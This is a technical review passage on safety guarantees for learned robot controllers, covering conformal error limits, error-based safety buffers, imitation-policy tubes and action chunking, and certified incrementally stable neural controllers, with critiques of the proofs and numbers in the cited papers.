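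Held-out data can bound the model error without an assumption about smoothness. Suppose engineers keep 99 measured errors out of the training data and use the largest as the bound. If the next error is equally likely to take any rank among the hundred, it exceeds this bound with a probability of at most 1 percent. This method, *conformal prediction*, assumes that the order of the measurements carries no information. But a robot's successive errors resemble each other, and a new filter takes the robot to new states. Even when the assumption holds, the 1 percent applies to each measurement separately, so errors above the bound accumulate over a long run.

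### Error limits computed during operation

More recent filters learn continuously. The filter in *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (2025) loads a new network whenever training on recent motion produces one. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) adds a limit on the network's error. Its filter runs at 100 Hz and permits only commands that are safe for every error within the limit. The network is updated twice a second. The limit is updated ten times a second by conformal prediction, which gives more weight to recent errors.

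Pan and colleagues calculate the limit in two ways. The approximate version estimates the real motion from differences between successive states. The other version compares predicted with measured states and converts the result using Lipschitz constants. In one simulation, the robot had to follow a path that ran through a spherical obstacle with a radius of 3 metres, while an unknown force alternately pulled it in and pushed it away. The averages over ten trials were as follows:

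| Filter | Lowest h, m² | Time in violation | Average distance | Time the real error was within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case, no learning | 5.57 | 0% | 1.59 m | 100% |
| Adaptive, hand-tuned | −0.42 | 42.5% | 0.28 m | – |
| Learned online, approximate limit | 0.56 | 0% | 0.36 m | 63.9% |
| Learned online, Lipschitz limit | 6.66 | 0% | 2.62 m | 97.3% |

The hand-tuned filter assumes that the error is a known function of the state times unknown constants. The alternating force violates this assumption, and the filter let the robot get about 7 centimetres into the obstacle. With the approximate limit, the learned filter prevented collisions and let the robot get much closer to the obstacle than the worst-case filter did. With the Lipschitz limit, it kept the robot further away than the filter without learning did.

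Pan and colleagues aimed for 60 percent coverage, and with the approximate limit, the real error exceeded the limit more than a third of the time. The absence of collisions is therefore due largely to caution elsewhere in the filter. They also treat 60 percent coverage at each moment as if it guaranteed a 60 percent chance of staying safe throughout, which does not follow. Their formula also omits the penalty that the standard theorem for weighted conformal prediction subtracts when the data drift.

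The Lipschitz version contains a mistake. It bounds the model error by L/2 + (L_h + 2)q, where q bounds the state prediction error, L_h is the network's Lipschitz constant, and L bounds how fast the model error changes over time. The proof compares two moments one second apart on the same predicted path, but the algorithm measures q on predictions one step ahead, which is 0.01 seconds in the simulation. A constant unmodelled acceleration of 1 metre per second squared changes the speed by only 0.01 metres per second in that time. If L and L_h are close to zero, the formula then gives a bound of about 0.02 when the error is 1. Repeating the argument with the step length Δ gives a bound of roughly q/Δ + LΔ/2, which is correct in this example. With a 0.01-second step, this also makes the L term, which Pan and colleagues blame for most of the caution, 100 times smaller. However, dividing by Δ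 amplifies sensor noise.

The hardware test used the approximate limit with a target of 90 percent. A 38-gram quadrotor flew a figure of eight in a wind of 7.6 metres per second and had to stay at least 1 metre from the centres of two obstacles. In the flight Pan and colleagues show, it kept a safe distance from both.

Unlike the Segway test, the quadrotor test sets the limit before each command. But the limit is based on the last second of flight, so it is reliable only if the next moment is similar. When the quadrotor enters the fans' airstream, the larger errors raise the limit only once they make up about a tenth of the errors' total weight, which takes a tenth of a second if all errors are weighted equally. Pan and colleagues also smooth the network's prediction and the measurements before comparing them, so the limit can miss short gusts.

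Other recent work models the disturbance as random. Pan and colleagues describe SHIELD, which learns such a model from a humanoid's recorded motion and uses it in a barrier filter. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a test without a learned error model, in which a four-legged Unitree GO2 crossed a slippery, slanted ramp. The robot consistently slid out of the safe set with a filter that ignored the disturbance, while a filter that allowed for random disturbances succeeded in four of five runs.

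### Buffers that shrink with the tracking error

A bound in advance is easier to get when engineers know the form of the model error and lack only its constants, such as the stiffness of a spring. Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025), in *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)*, assume that these constants θ lie in a known range. Their controller simulates a reference robot that moves as the real one should, and it adjusts its estimate θ̂ according to the difference e between the two. The Lyapunov function

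V = eᵀPe + |θ̂ − θ|²/γ

satisfies V' = −eᵀQe ≤ 0, where P and Q are positive definite matrices and γ sets the speed of adaptation. The starting value of V therefore gives a limit E₁ that |e| never exceeds. Because the reference input changes over time, LaSalle's principle does not apply directly, but a related result, Barbalat's lemma, shows that e tends to zero. The estimate θ̂ may stay wrong, so the robot can become predictable without ever identifying its parameters.

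The filter keeps the reference robot's distance from the boundary greater than its distance from the real robot. On the rail, if the real robot is 3 centimetres ahead of its reference, the reference stays at least 3 centimetres from the wall. As e decreases, this buffer shrinks to a small fixed margin, whereas a worst-case filter would always keep its full margin.

The proof requires the safe set to be wider than E₁ everywhere, because otherwise moving the reference away from one boundary could push the real robot across the opposite one. In a simulation of a mass on a spring that has to avoid a pillar, E₁ was 1.41, below the limit of 2.00. However, the formula for E₁ uses the true initial error in θ̂, which an engineer would not know. If the 1.41 comes from that error and the mass starts on its reference, E₁ would reach about 3.5 in the worst case within the stated parameter ranges, violating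 the condition.

A second version of the method has no width requirement and allows for an unknown mass, but its commands chattered when the controller ran at 100 Hz. Both versions kept the mass clear of the pillar in the simulations, while letting it come closer than two earlier adaptive filters did. Neither version accounts for motor limits or disturbances outside the assumed form, such as wind, and Fisher and colleagues did not test either one on a real robot.

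## From action errors of an imitation policy to constraint violations

*Imitation policies* are networks that learn to copy the actions of an expert, such as a human operator or a planning program too slow to run on the robot. Here, a safety buffer like the one around Fisher and colleagues' reference robot surrounds the expert's path instead. No safety layer corrects the network's actions, so safety depends on how closely the network copies a safe expert.

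### A tube around the expert's path

Let π*(x) be the expert's action in state x and π̂(x) the copy's. Under the copy, the robot moves as it would under the expert with the disturbance d = π̂(x) − π*(x) added to every command. ISS limits the distance to a fixed target, but the expert's position keeps changing. *Incremental ISS* compares two trajectories instead. Let x(t) and y(t) be trajectories of the same system under the disturbances d_x and d_y. The system is incrementally ISS if there are a β of class KL and a γ of class K such that, for every such pair,

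|x(t) − y(t)| ≤ β(|x(0) − y(0)|, t) + γ(sup |d_x − d_y|)

Let y be the expert's path, with d_y = 0, and let both robots start in the same state. Then the first term is zero, and the gap never exceeds γ(ε), where ε is the largest action error. The states within γ(ε) of the expert's state at each moment form a *tube*.

On the rail, suppose the expert drives to a station at position p with the speed u = 2(p − x), and the copy's speed is off by at most 0.1 metres per second. The gap z between the two robots obeys z' = −2z + d, so

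|z(t)| ≤ (0.1/2)(1 − e^(−2t))

and the tube has a radius of 0.05 metres. Without action errors, any two robots under this expert would approach each other at a *contraction rate* of 2 per second. The radius is the action error divided by that rate.

The next step leads from the tube to the constraint. If k changes by at most L per unit of distance and the tube has radius r, the copy's constraint value is at most Lr above the expert's. The copy therefore stays safe if every demonstration satisfies the tightened constraint

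k(x) + Lr ≤ 0

On the rail, the station must be at least 5 centimetres in front of the wall. With ATACOM, engineers can add a safety margin at any time, but here the expert has to keep the margin while recording the demonstrations, before anyone knows how accurately the policy will imitate the expert.

Some safe experts are not incrementally ISS. Suppose an expert passes a pillar on whichever side is nearer. Two robots that start a millimetre apart may then take paths as far apart as the pillar is wide. Both paths are safe, but near the dividing line a tiny action error can send the imitation policy around the other side, so no narrow tube around the expert's path contains the imitator's path.

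### Errors in states the expert never visits

Training measures the action error in states the expert visited, but the bound depends on the error in states the imitation policy visits. The same circularity arises with learned model errors, and a limit on how fast the error grows can again resolve it.

Suppose the copy's error is at most 0.02 metres per second on the expert's path and grows by at most m metres per second for every metre away from it. The expert's correction, which grows by 2 metres per second for every metre, balances the largest such error at a gap of 0.02/(2 − m) metres. For m = 1.6, this gives a tube with a radius of 5 centimetres, and the error at its edge can reach 0.1 metres per second, five times the value measured in training. If m is 2 or more, there is no bound. For example, a copy that outputs zero speed everywhere near the station agrees perfectly with an expert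 parked there, but does not return after a push.

In *TaSIL*, Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give a condition that removes the circularity. If the action error is at most γ⁻¹(r) throughout a tube of radius r around the expert's path, the gap never exceeds r. The proof is a simple induction over discrete time steps. While the copy is inside the tube, its action error is small enough to keep it inside at the next step. When the expert provides only recordings, this condition is hard to meet because there are no data from the rest of the tube.

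### Training data from inside the tube

Tsukamoto and Chung (2021), in *Learning-based Robust Motion Planning with Guaranteed Stability*, generate the missing data before training. Their method, LAG-ROS, requires a known model of the robot. The expert is a program that plans a path and adds a tracking controller, which pulls the robot back to the plan. Convex optimisation finds a *contraction metric*, a way of measuring distance in which neighbouring trajectories approach each other at a guaranteed rate a. With action error at most ε and outside disturbance at most ω, the tube has the radius

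r(t) = √χ · (bε + ω)/a · (1 − e^(−at))

Here b is the largest factor by which a command can affect the motion, and χ ≥ 1 accounts for the difference between the metric and ordinary distance. On the rail, χ and b are both 1, and the formula again gives 0.05 metres.

The planner computes the expert's paths with constraints tightened by r(t). The software then samples states throughout the tube, uses the tracking controller to compute the correct command for each, and trains the network on these state-command pairs. The trained network needs neither the planner nor the plan while the robot moves.

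The published proof claims that the imitation policy only needs to be accurate inside the tube. The proof is circular, because it assumes that the robot is in the tube to show that it stays there. Requiring the same accuracy in a slightly wider tube fixes this. The error limit is an assumption, as Tsukamoto and Chung acknowledge. They aimed for ε = 0.01 with 50,000 training samples and checked the error on test data, but test data can miss the largest error.

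Their 2021 simulations compared LAG-ROS with a network that copied only the planned commands, without the tracking corrections. In 50 runs of balancing a pole on a cart, LAG-ROS succeeded every time and the simpler network succeeded 40 percent of the time. A planner that recomputed its path during the run also succeeded every time, but it needed 0.1 seconds per command, compared with 0.03 for LAG-ROS. However, the tube's radius approached 3.15, and the state includes the pole's angle in radians. A pole hanging straight down is 3.14 radians from upright, so this tube excludes very little. A run also counted as a success once the state came within this radius of its target.

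In the second task, several robots had to reach their targets without hitting each other or round obstacles. LAG-ROS succeeded in more than 90 percent of runs at every disturbance level, while the planner that recomputed its path stayed below 50 percent. The theorem does not explain this result, because the tube's radius of 0.125 and contraction rate of 0.3 per second allow for a total disturbance of at most 0.0375. The simulations applied disturbances of 0.4 and more, for which the formula gives a radius of at least 1.3. The success rate counts both collisions and late arrivals as failures, without separating them.

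Tsukamoto and Chung also bound the error with the simpler network, and their bound grows exponentially with time. It is only an upper limit, so the error itself need not grow. For the rail, the bound allows a gap of 20 metres after three seconds, but the actual gap never exceeds 5 centimetres.

### Matching the expert's derivatives

Pfrommer and colleagues keep the original demonstrations but change the training loss. Their method, Taylor series imitation learning (TaSIL), penalises differences between the network's and the expert's actions, and also differences between the derivatives of their policies with respect to the state. This teaches the network how the expert would react to a small deviation, even if the demonstrations contain none.

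On the rail, suppose the action error on the path is 0.02, the error in the first derivative is 0.1, and curvature adds at most z² to the difference between the policies. The radius r then satisfies 2r = 0.02 + 0.1r + r², which gives 1.1 centimetres instead of 5.

The gain γ determines how many derivatives the network must match. Suppose γ(s) is proportional to s^ν for small s. A gap of r then requires an action error of order r^(1/ν) or less. If the network matches the actions and their first p derivatives, the remaining difference grows like r^(p+1), which is small enough if p + 1 > 1/ν. Matching the actions alone is therefore enough for ν > 1, adding the first derivative is enough for ν > 1/2, and adding the second as well is enough for ν > 1/3. The rail has ν = 1, so the network must also match the first derivative.

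An expert that is a network or a formula can supply derivatives. For a human expert, software has to estimate them, which requires the human to also label states close to the path. Because one constant in the theory is known only to be less than a million, the theory shows how the sufficient number of demonstrations grows as the tube narrows, but not how many a particular robot needs.

In 2022, Pfrommer and colleagues tested the prediction on an artificial system with ten state components and an adjustable ν. Performance began to deteriorate near the predicted thresholds of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. They also trained walking robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo on demonstrations of 300 steps. With the first derivative added, plain imitation matched or nearly matched DAgger and DART, two established methods that collect extra data. In DAgger, the expert labels states that the copy has visited, while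 DART disturbs the expert during the demonstrations. The tests measured reward and distance from the expert's path, so they tested the tube but not whether the robots satisfied a constraint.

### When a small error grows exponentially

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that demonstrations alone can be insufficient even for a very stable system. A run lasts H steps, and the learner receives n noiseless demonstrations but does not know the dynamics f. The stability assumption is an exponential form of incremental ISS. For constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1, any two trajectories x and y with commands u and v satisfy

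|x_{t+1} − y_{t+1}| ≤ Cρ^t|x₁ − y₁| + Σ Cρ^(t−i)|u_i − v_i|

where the sum runs over the steps i = 1 to t. This holds for the robot without feedback and, with u and v as commands added to the expert's, for the robot under the expert. The expert is deterministic, and both the expert and the dynamics are smooth.

The theorem covers every algorithm that learns only from the demonstrations and returns a "simple" policy. A simple policy chooses its action from the current state alone. Its average action is a smooth function of the state, with slope at most L and curvature at most M, and any random noise has the same distribution in every state. The algorithm can use supervised imitation, offline reinforcement learning, or inverse reinforcement learning without further trials.

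For any integers q ≥ 1 and s ≥ 2, let E_n = n^(−s/q). Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of problems with q + 2 state components, and a bounded cost that changes only gradually with state and action. For all n and all H ≥ 2, two statements hold:

- Some algorithm of this kind has an expected action error on the expert's states of at most C₁E_n, for every problem in the family.
- For every algorithm of this kind, some problem in the family makes the copy's expected cost exceed the expert's by at least C₂ · min(1.05^H · E_n, 1/(ML²)).

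The constants C₁ and C₂ depend only on q and s. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200, but the second term eventually caps the growth. This is a worst-case result. Each learner fails on some system in the family but may do well on an ordinary robot.

The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. The state has two components, x₁ and x₂, and near the resting point every demonstration has x₁ = 0. The data show that the expert cancels the influence of x₂ on x₁, but not how the expert reacts to x₁ itself. Suppose the copy reacts with the command qx₁, where q is now a feedback gain. With one choice of the paper's parameter, each step then multiplies x₁ by 1.125 + q in the first system and by −0.969 + q in the second. The two factors differ by more than 2, so at least one has an absolute value above 1. Even the best compromise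 for q lets x₁ grow in size by 4.7 percent per step, or about a hundredfold in 100 steps.

The first small error in x₁ comes from a different starting region, where the expert's action follows a complicated function that n demonstrations determine only approximately. Both systems are stable without feedback, so sending no commands would be safe, but it would not imitate the expert. Copying the expert's response to x₂ removes an influence that stabilises the first system.

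The result is consistent with the tube argument. The expert's system damps any bounded action error, but here the copy's error grows with distance from the path faster than the system can damp it, as on the rail when m is above 2. LAG-ROS avoids this problem by using a known model, and TaSIL avoids it by using derivatives that the recordings do not contain.

If the dynamics may be unstable without feedback, the lower bound strengthens to C₂ · min(2^H · E_n, 1) and holds for every algorithm that learns only from demonstrations, including those whose policies use memory or arbitrary randomness. This version requires a state with many components, at least 43 for a run of 100 steps.

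In simulations of the hard stable system, the imitation policy's deviation increased during training even as its error on held-out expert data fell. Random commands did better than all the learned policies. Simchowitz and colleagues measured the largest deviation in the direction that the demonstrations leave out. That deviation would violate a constraint if there were a wall on that side.

### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

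Many current robot policies output a *chunk* of several actions, which the robot carries out before the network receives the state again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that chunks can prevent errors from growing exponentially. Later actions in a chunk depend on an earlier state, so a chunked policy is not "simple".

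In a one-dimensional example, the robot follows x_next = 0.9x + u, and an imitation policy has learned the harmful reaction u = 0.2x. If the policy reacts at every step, a deviation grows by 10 percent per step and more than doubles in eight steps. If it instead plans eight actions ahead with the wrong internal model x_next = −0.9x + u, the deviation shrinks in that model, so the planned actions shrink too. The real robot's own stability then reduces the deviation to 48 percent of its initial size by the end of the eight steps. Neither the model nor the reaction has to be correct, as long as the reaction stabilises the model.

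The theorem requires the real dynamics to be exponentially incrementally ISS without feedback. The policies must have bounded slopes, and the chunked policy must come from a policy and a model that are stable together. The chunk must also exceed a minimum length, which grows only logarithmically with the stability constants and slopes. The expected squared gap, summed over the run, is then at most a constant times the squared action error on the expert's data, however long the run. (The sum counts each step as at most 1 and includes the difference in actions.)

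Markov's inequality turns this bound on an average into a probabilistic bound on the largest gap, which is what the tube limits. The probability that the gap ever exceeds r, for r up to 1, is at most the expected sum divided by r². For this to guarantee at most a 1 percent chance of leaving a 5-centimetre tube during a run, the expected sum must be no more than 0.000025. Zhang and colleagues do not give the theorem's constant as a number, so the action error alone is not enough to tell whether a policy meets this target.

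Robots often satisfy the stability condition when the policy outputs desired hand positions and a fast low-level controller tracks them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated tool-hanging task with 50 or 100 demonstrations, evaluating three networks per setting in 50 runs each. Executing somewhat longer chunks greatly improved the success rate, whereas predicting more actions without executing them helped much less. Very long chunks lowered the success rate again. At 20 actions per second, the policy cannot react for 1.6 seconds while it executes a chunk of 32. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that lacks the required stability, chunking greatly reduced performance.

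For such systems, Zhang and colleagues instead change how the data are collected. While the expert demonstrates, software adds random noise of size up to σ to the commands the robot executes but records the commands the expert intended. The noise moves the robot in the same directions as later action errors would, so the data show how the expert recovers. In the pair of hard systems, such data would reveal the missing reaction to x₁.

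The theorem requires smooth dynamics and policies, an expert that makes the system exponentially incrementally input-to-state stable, and noise below a threshold set by the smoothness. If half the demonstrations are noisy and half are clean, the expected squared gap is at most proportional to the length of the run times the squared action error, divided by σ². Training only on noisy demonstrations can leave an error that more data does not remove. On HalfCheetah, adding noise of about 0.4 to each command, on a scale from −1 to 1, raised performance to the level of DAgger and DART without querying the expert further.

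The noise also makes data collection less safe. On the rail, noise of up to 0.2 metres per second can push the expert 10 centimetres off its path, so the noisy demonstrations need twice the margin that the copy needs later. The experiments measured success and reward, not how close a robot came to a limit.

### Diffusion policies and counted violations

Several recent papers apply these ideas to *diffusion policies*, which produce a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. *Tube Diffusion Policy* (2026) derives an ISS-type bound on the distance from a demonstrated path. It assumes that the action error is bounded between corrections and that a diffusion step shrinks the distance at each correction. *SegDiff* (2026) assumes one error limit for the entire state space, which removes the circularity but also excludes the growing errors on which the lower bound of Simchowitz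 and colleagues depends.

*Factored Diffusion Policies* (2026) instead assumes that the tracking controller is stable, an assumption that does not depend on how the network produces its commands. If the controller shrinks deviations by a factor λ per step, then under a command error Δ with gain B and a further disturbance w, the deviation stays within a tube of radius (BΔ + w)/(1 − λ). These three analyses bound deviations between paths or states. Bounding constraint violations also requires the tightening step and a measured action error.

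The action of a vision-language-action model such as π0 depends on camera images and a language instruction as well as the robot's state. A change in lighting can alter the action even when the robot's state stays the same, so a network that is accurate throughout a tube of robot states may still make a large error. Tölle and colleagues' trials with π0 did not test a bound of this kind.

*Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025) proves that a contracting expert system is incrementally ISS and uses this to bound the imitation gap. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) add constraints to this approach in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*. They combine TaSIL with an adaptive controller that counteracts disturbances, and penalise the network during training when its next predicted state violates a tightened constraint. They derive the tightening from a limit ρ on the root-mean-square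 deviation. With two constraints of slope 1 and a permitted risk of 5 percent, a ρ of 5 centimetres requires a margin of 32 centimetres, because ρ only loosely limits rare large deviations.

In Aboudonia and Hovakimyan's simulation, the expert flew a drone in a circle of radius 0.8, and the limits on both horizontal coordinates were also 0.8. The expert therefore touched the limits, and the policies trained to imitate it without tightening entered the unsafe region even without disturbances. The policy trained with tightening turned inward near the limits. They plot these paths but do not count the violations, and they chose ρ by experiment instead of computing it. The policy was a small network with two layers of 32 neurons, not a diffusion policy.

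*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) counts violations. Training alternates between copying the expert and moving the network's actions towards the nearest safe ones, and no filter runs afterwards. In a simulated car race, the share of episodes with a violation fell from 15 percent to 1 percent, with the same lap time as unconstrained imitation. Adding a penalty for violations to the training objective instead left about six times as many violating episodes as the alternating method, even at the best penalty setting. The proof shows that, under conditions on how the safety steps work, violations vanish on the training states as training continues. It does not cover other states that the car reaches through its own errors.

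## Neural controllers certified as incrementally stable

Cao and Borrelli's proof covers only the training states, but Lipschitz constants can extend a proof to the states in between. *Formally Verified Neural Network Controllers for Incremental Input-to-State Stability* (Basu, Dey and Jagtap, 2025) uses this idea to train a network controller together with a second network, the *certificate*, which is meant to prove that the controlled system is incrementally ISS. The tube argument for imitation policies requires an expert with this property, which the training is supposed to provide without a model of the robot.

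### Three inequalities

The controller u = g(x, w) reads the state x and an external input w, such as an operator's command. Let x⁺ and y⁺ be the states one step after x and y, under the inputs w and v. The certificate V(x, y) is a Lyapunov function for the gap between two trajectories:

a₁|x − y| ≤ V(x, y) ≤ a₂|x − y|

V(x⁺, y⁺) − V(x, y) ≤ −a₃|x − y| + b|w − v|

Engineers choose the positive constants before training. (The paper also allows powers of the distances.) If the inputs are equal, V shrinks by at least the fraction a₃/a₂ at each step, so the trajectories converge.

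The samples cover only a bounded region of states, and outside it the inequalities may fail. The region itself therefore has to be forward invariant, which a barrier condition is meant to ensure:

k(x⁺) ≤ κk(x), with 0 ≤ κ ≤ 1

Here k is negative inside the region and zero on its boundary, so a state in the region can't have a successor outside it.

### From samples to every state

The training software needs only a simulator that returns the next state for any state and command. It samples states and inputs so densely that every possible one lies within a distance ε of a sample. At the samples, each inequality must hold with a margin m to spare. If L limits how fast the two sides of any inequality can drift apart between samples, the inequalities hold everywhere as long as

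Lε ≤ m

For the decrease of V, the paper's constant is

L = √2·L_V(L_x + √2·L_u·L_g + 1) + 2(a₃ + b)

where L_x and L_u are the Lipschitz constants of the motion with respect to state and control, and L_V and L_g are those of the two networks. The training loss includes a matrix condition that enforces L_V and L_g. The software estimates L_x and L_u from samples.

One test system is a single-joint arm whose state consists of an angle and a speed, both between −π/4 and π/4. With L_V = 1, L_x = 1.01, L_u = 0.01, L_g = 40, a₃ = 0.0001 and b = 0.01, L is 3.663. The samples have ε = 0.0157, so Lε is 0.0575. Training reached a margin of 0.0579, which passes the test because it exceeds Lε by 0.0004.

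On a square grid, the point furthest from all samples is in the middle of a cell, so ε = 0.0157 allows a spacing of 0.022. This spacing requires 71 values per axis, or 5,041 states. The external input ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 and needs 32 values. Because the decrease condition compares two states and two inputs, a full check covers (5,041 × 32)², or about 26 billion, combinations. Halving ε multiplies this number by 64. A seven-joint arm has 14 state components, and using 71 values for each would give about 10²⁶ states, even before pairing them.

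Basu and colleagues test four simulated systems with one to three state components:

| System | State components | Lε | Margin m | Average training time | Inputs compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar system | 1 | 0.0013 | 0.0015 | 45 minutes | 0.2 and 0.3 |
| One-joint arm | 2 | 0.0575 | 0.0579 | 2.5 hours | 0.4 and 0.3 |
| Jet engine | 2 | 0.0168 | 0.0169 | 2.5 hours | −0.15 and −0.3 |
| Rotating spacecraft | 3 | 0.0456 | 0.0460 | 6.5 hours | −sin k and cos²(k/2) at step k |

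The times cover only successful runs. There is no separate verification time, because the final check is a single comparison of Lε with m. For the jet engine, the paper lists ε = 0.0157 but uses 0.005 in the test. With the listed value, Lε would be three times the margin m.

These inputs all enter through the controller, so the experiments show how trajectories respond to different commands, not to external disturbances.

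### Errors in the published certificates

The test as printed can never succeed because the samples include pairs with x = y, for which the first inequality with its margin requires both V ≥ m and V ≤ −m. Training may have skipped close pairs, but for the arm it would have to skip all pairs closer than 2m/(a₂ − a₁), or 0.23. The remaining inequalities could then show at most that trajectories come fairly close to each other, not that they converge.

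The arm's region also cannot be forward invariant. If the arm is at an angle of π/4 with positive speed, its next angle is above π/4 whatever the torque, because torque changes the speed first. The jet engine has the same problem, since its control acts directly on only one of its two state components. For the arm, a combined constraint on position and speed, as in ATACOM, would solve the problem.

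The spacecraft can control all three of its rotation speeds directly, so its box can be invariant, but the reported margin is impossible. The margin would require V to fall by at least 0.046 in every 0.01-second step when the inputs are equal. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, an invariant box contains a resting state for each constant input. Given the stated limit on how fast the controller's output varies, no state in the box can then move by more than about 0.006 per step. V has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it can fall by at most about 0.008 per step.

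The plotted trajectories converge or settle at a constant distance, so the controllers may well be stable, but the printed numbers do not prove it. A contraction metric like Tsukamoto and Chung's would avoid the problem with close pairs. It checks how small deviations shrink at single states, so the arm would need about 161,000 checks instead of 26 billion, but the simulator would have to supply derivatives.

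Even a valid certificate with these constants would say little about distances. For the arm, a₁ = 0.00001 and a₂ = 0.5, and the inequalities bound the final gap by

a₂b/(a₁a₃) · |w − v|

This bound is five million times the difference between the inputs. The tested inputs differ by 0.1, so the bound is 500,000, while the region is less than 2.3 across. The paper's own proof gives a factor of about 100 because it uses the lower limit on V where it needs the upper one. Even that factor gives a bound of 10, which is larger than the region.

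In *Neural Incremental Input-to-State Stable Control Lyapunov Functions for Unknown Continuous-time Systems*, Basu, Dey and Jagtap (2025) apply the method to the same four systems in continuous time. The barrier condition now limits how fast the state may approach the boundary, and the networks must satisfy it along with the conditions on V. Since V' contains the gradient of V, extending the result between samples requires a limit on how fast that gradient changes. They obtain this limit by bounding the gradient with another network, whose Lipschitz constant standard methods can estimate. As in discrete time, a box of angles and speeds is not invariant for the arm.

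### Practical stability with a learned model

Sangeerth, Sundarsingh and colleagues (2025), in *Controller for Incremental Input-to-State Practical Stabilization of Partially Unknown Systems*, derive V by hand and learn part of the model instead. Their robots obey

x₁' = x₂, x₂' = f(x) + g(x)u

where x₁ holds the positions and x₂ the speeds. The effect g of the motors is known and invertible, and a Gaussian process estimates f from noisy measurements. The controller cancels the estimate of f, adds feedback that draws trajectories together, and corrects the command when a barrier condition requires it. They prove *incremental input-to-state practical stability*, which adds a constant c to the incremental ISS bound on the gap between two trajectories. This constant remains even if both trajectories start in the same state and receive the same input.

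The constant c arises because the proof limits only the size of the model error. Suppose a robot on the rail follows x' = −2x + e(x), where the unmodelled speed e(x) is at most 0.1 metres per second in either direction. The errors of two such robots can differ by up to 0.2 metres per second, which gives c = 0.2/2, or 10 centimetres. If e(x) = 0.1 sin(50x), for example, one robot can come to rest about 4.3 centimetres to the left of zero and another the same distance to the right, so they stay about 8.5 centimetres apart. If the error also changed by less than 2 metres per second per metre, the feedback would outweigh the difference in errors and the robots would converge. An imperfect model therefore requires a positive c only when nothing limits how fast its error varies with position.

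When engineers tighten a constraint to allow for the gap, as they do for an imitation policy, c permanently enlarges the margin. On the rail, a c of 10 centimetres adds 10 centimetres to the margin, however closely the two inputs agree.

Sangeerth and colleagues simulate a two-joint arm with angles of up to 90 degrees and speeds of up to 0.2 radians per second. They train the Gaussian process on 800 samples, and its error stays below 0.19 with about 98 percent probability. Two trajectories with different starting states and inputs approach each other and remain within the predicted distance. However, c is 8.6 and no two states in the region are more than 4.5 apart, so the trajectories could not have exceeded the predicted distance while both stayed in the region.

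Most of this constant comes from the safety correction, which can differ between the two trajectories. Model error alone would allow the joint angles to differ by about 0.33 radians. The published value of 8.6 is still too low. When a joint is at its angle limit and moving slowly outwards, torque hardly affects the barrier function. At half the top speed, meeting the barrier condition takes a deceleration of about 6,700 radians per second squared, and the required deceleration grows without limit as the speed approaches zero. The formula for c uses the largest correction in the region, so it gives no finite value.

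The paper also bounds the violation directly, using an enlarged invariant set like those in input-to-state safety. The barrier function is 1 at the centre of the region and 0 on its boundary, and the model error can lower it to −0.95. This permits speeds of up to 0.39 radians per second and angles of up to 175 degrees, almost twice the original limits.

### A trained network inside fixed limits

Ravasio, Saccani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems*, avoid having to certify a network after training. A fixed base controller enforces the constraints, and a trained network may only add a limited correction:

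u = ū + K(x − x̄) + u_b

Here x̄ is the target state and ū is the command that holds it. The design procedure solves matrix inequalities for the gain K and an ellipsoid around x̄. All constraints hold inside the ellipsoid, which is forward invariant for every disturbance within a known limit and every u_b in a chosen box. Software clips the network's output to that box.

Suppose the base controller drives a robot on the rail towards a station at p with speed 2(p − x), and the correction and the disturbance are each at most 0.1 metres per second. A robot that starts within 10 centimetres of the station then stays within 10 centimetres of it, whatever the network outputs. The constraints therefore hold even if training stops early or never starts. A larger limit on the correction gives the network more influence but requires a wider margin, and if the limit is too large, the inequalities may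 have no useful solution.

Clipping is enough to protect the constraints, but returning to the target also requires a stable network. Ravasio and colleagues use a *recurrent equilibrium network*, which is stable for all values of its weights. Its input is the difference between the measured state and the state the model predicted, which equals the disturbance if the model is exact. The network's output then does not affect its input, so the two cannot form an unstable feedback loop. As the disturbance fades, the correction fades too, and the system returns to x̄. Since any weights give a stable network, ordinary gradient descent can minimise any objective that is differentiable almost everywhere.

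The test system is a simulated chemical process in which a flow of alkali controls the pH of a liquid. The pH must stay between 5.94 and 9.13 and the flow between 12.5 and 17. The model is a recurrent network with ten state components, fitted to simulator data. The training loss penalises acidic deviations more heavily because they do more environmental harm than alkaline ones. Averaged over 20 trajectories, training with this loss reduced acidic deviations by 7.9 percent compared with training on the ordinary tracking error, and the plotted flow stayed within its limits. These runs compare only losses, so the safety of stopping early rests on the proof.

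### What each method takes as known

| Method | Model | Further assumption | Outside disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | A simulator | Lipschitz constants of the motion | Not covered |
| Sangeerth and colleagues | Effect of the motors, plus noisy samples of the rest | Smoothness of the unknown part | Not covered |
| Ravasio and colleagues | A complete recurrent-network model and the current state | Largest disturbance | Covered up to that limit |

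Basu and colleagues need the least knowledge of the equations, but they use Lipschitz constants instead, which are hard to estimate from samples. They estimate L_x for the jet engine as 0.93, although the true value is at least 1, because a change in the second state component carries over in full to the next step. In the scalar system, the control enters as 0.01 tan(u), and their estimate of 0.01 for L_u is the smallest slope of this function instead of the largest. The test fails with the correct constant if the controller commands more than about 0.88.

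If the disturbance limit is too low, software can still measure the disturbance at every step and stop the robot when it exceeds the limit, but there is no such check for an underestimated Lipschitz constant.

A simulator also differs from the real robot, and the certificate leaves out this disturbance, though engineers could include it in the test. If the real next state differs from the simulated one by at most ω, this error changes V by at most L_V·ω, and the condition for V to decrease becomes Lε + L_V·ω ≤ m. For the one-joint arm, an unmodelled torque of 0.04, less than a tenth of the largest external input, would use up the whole spare margin.
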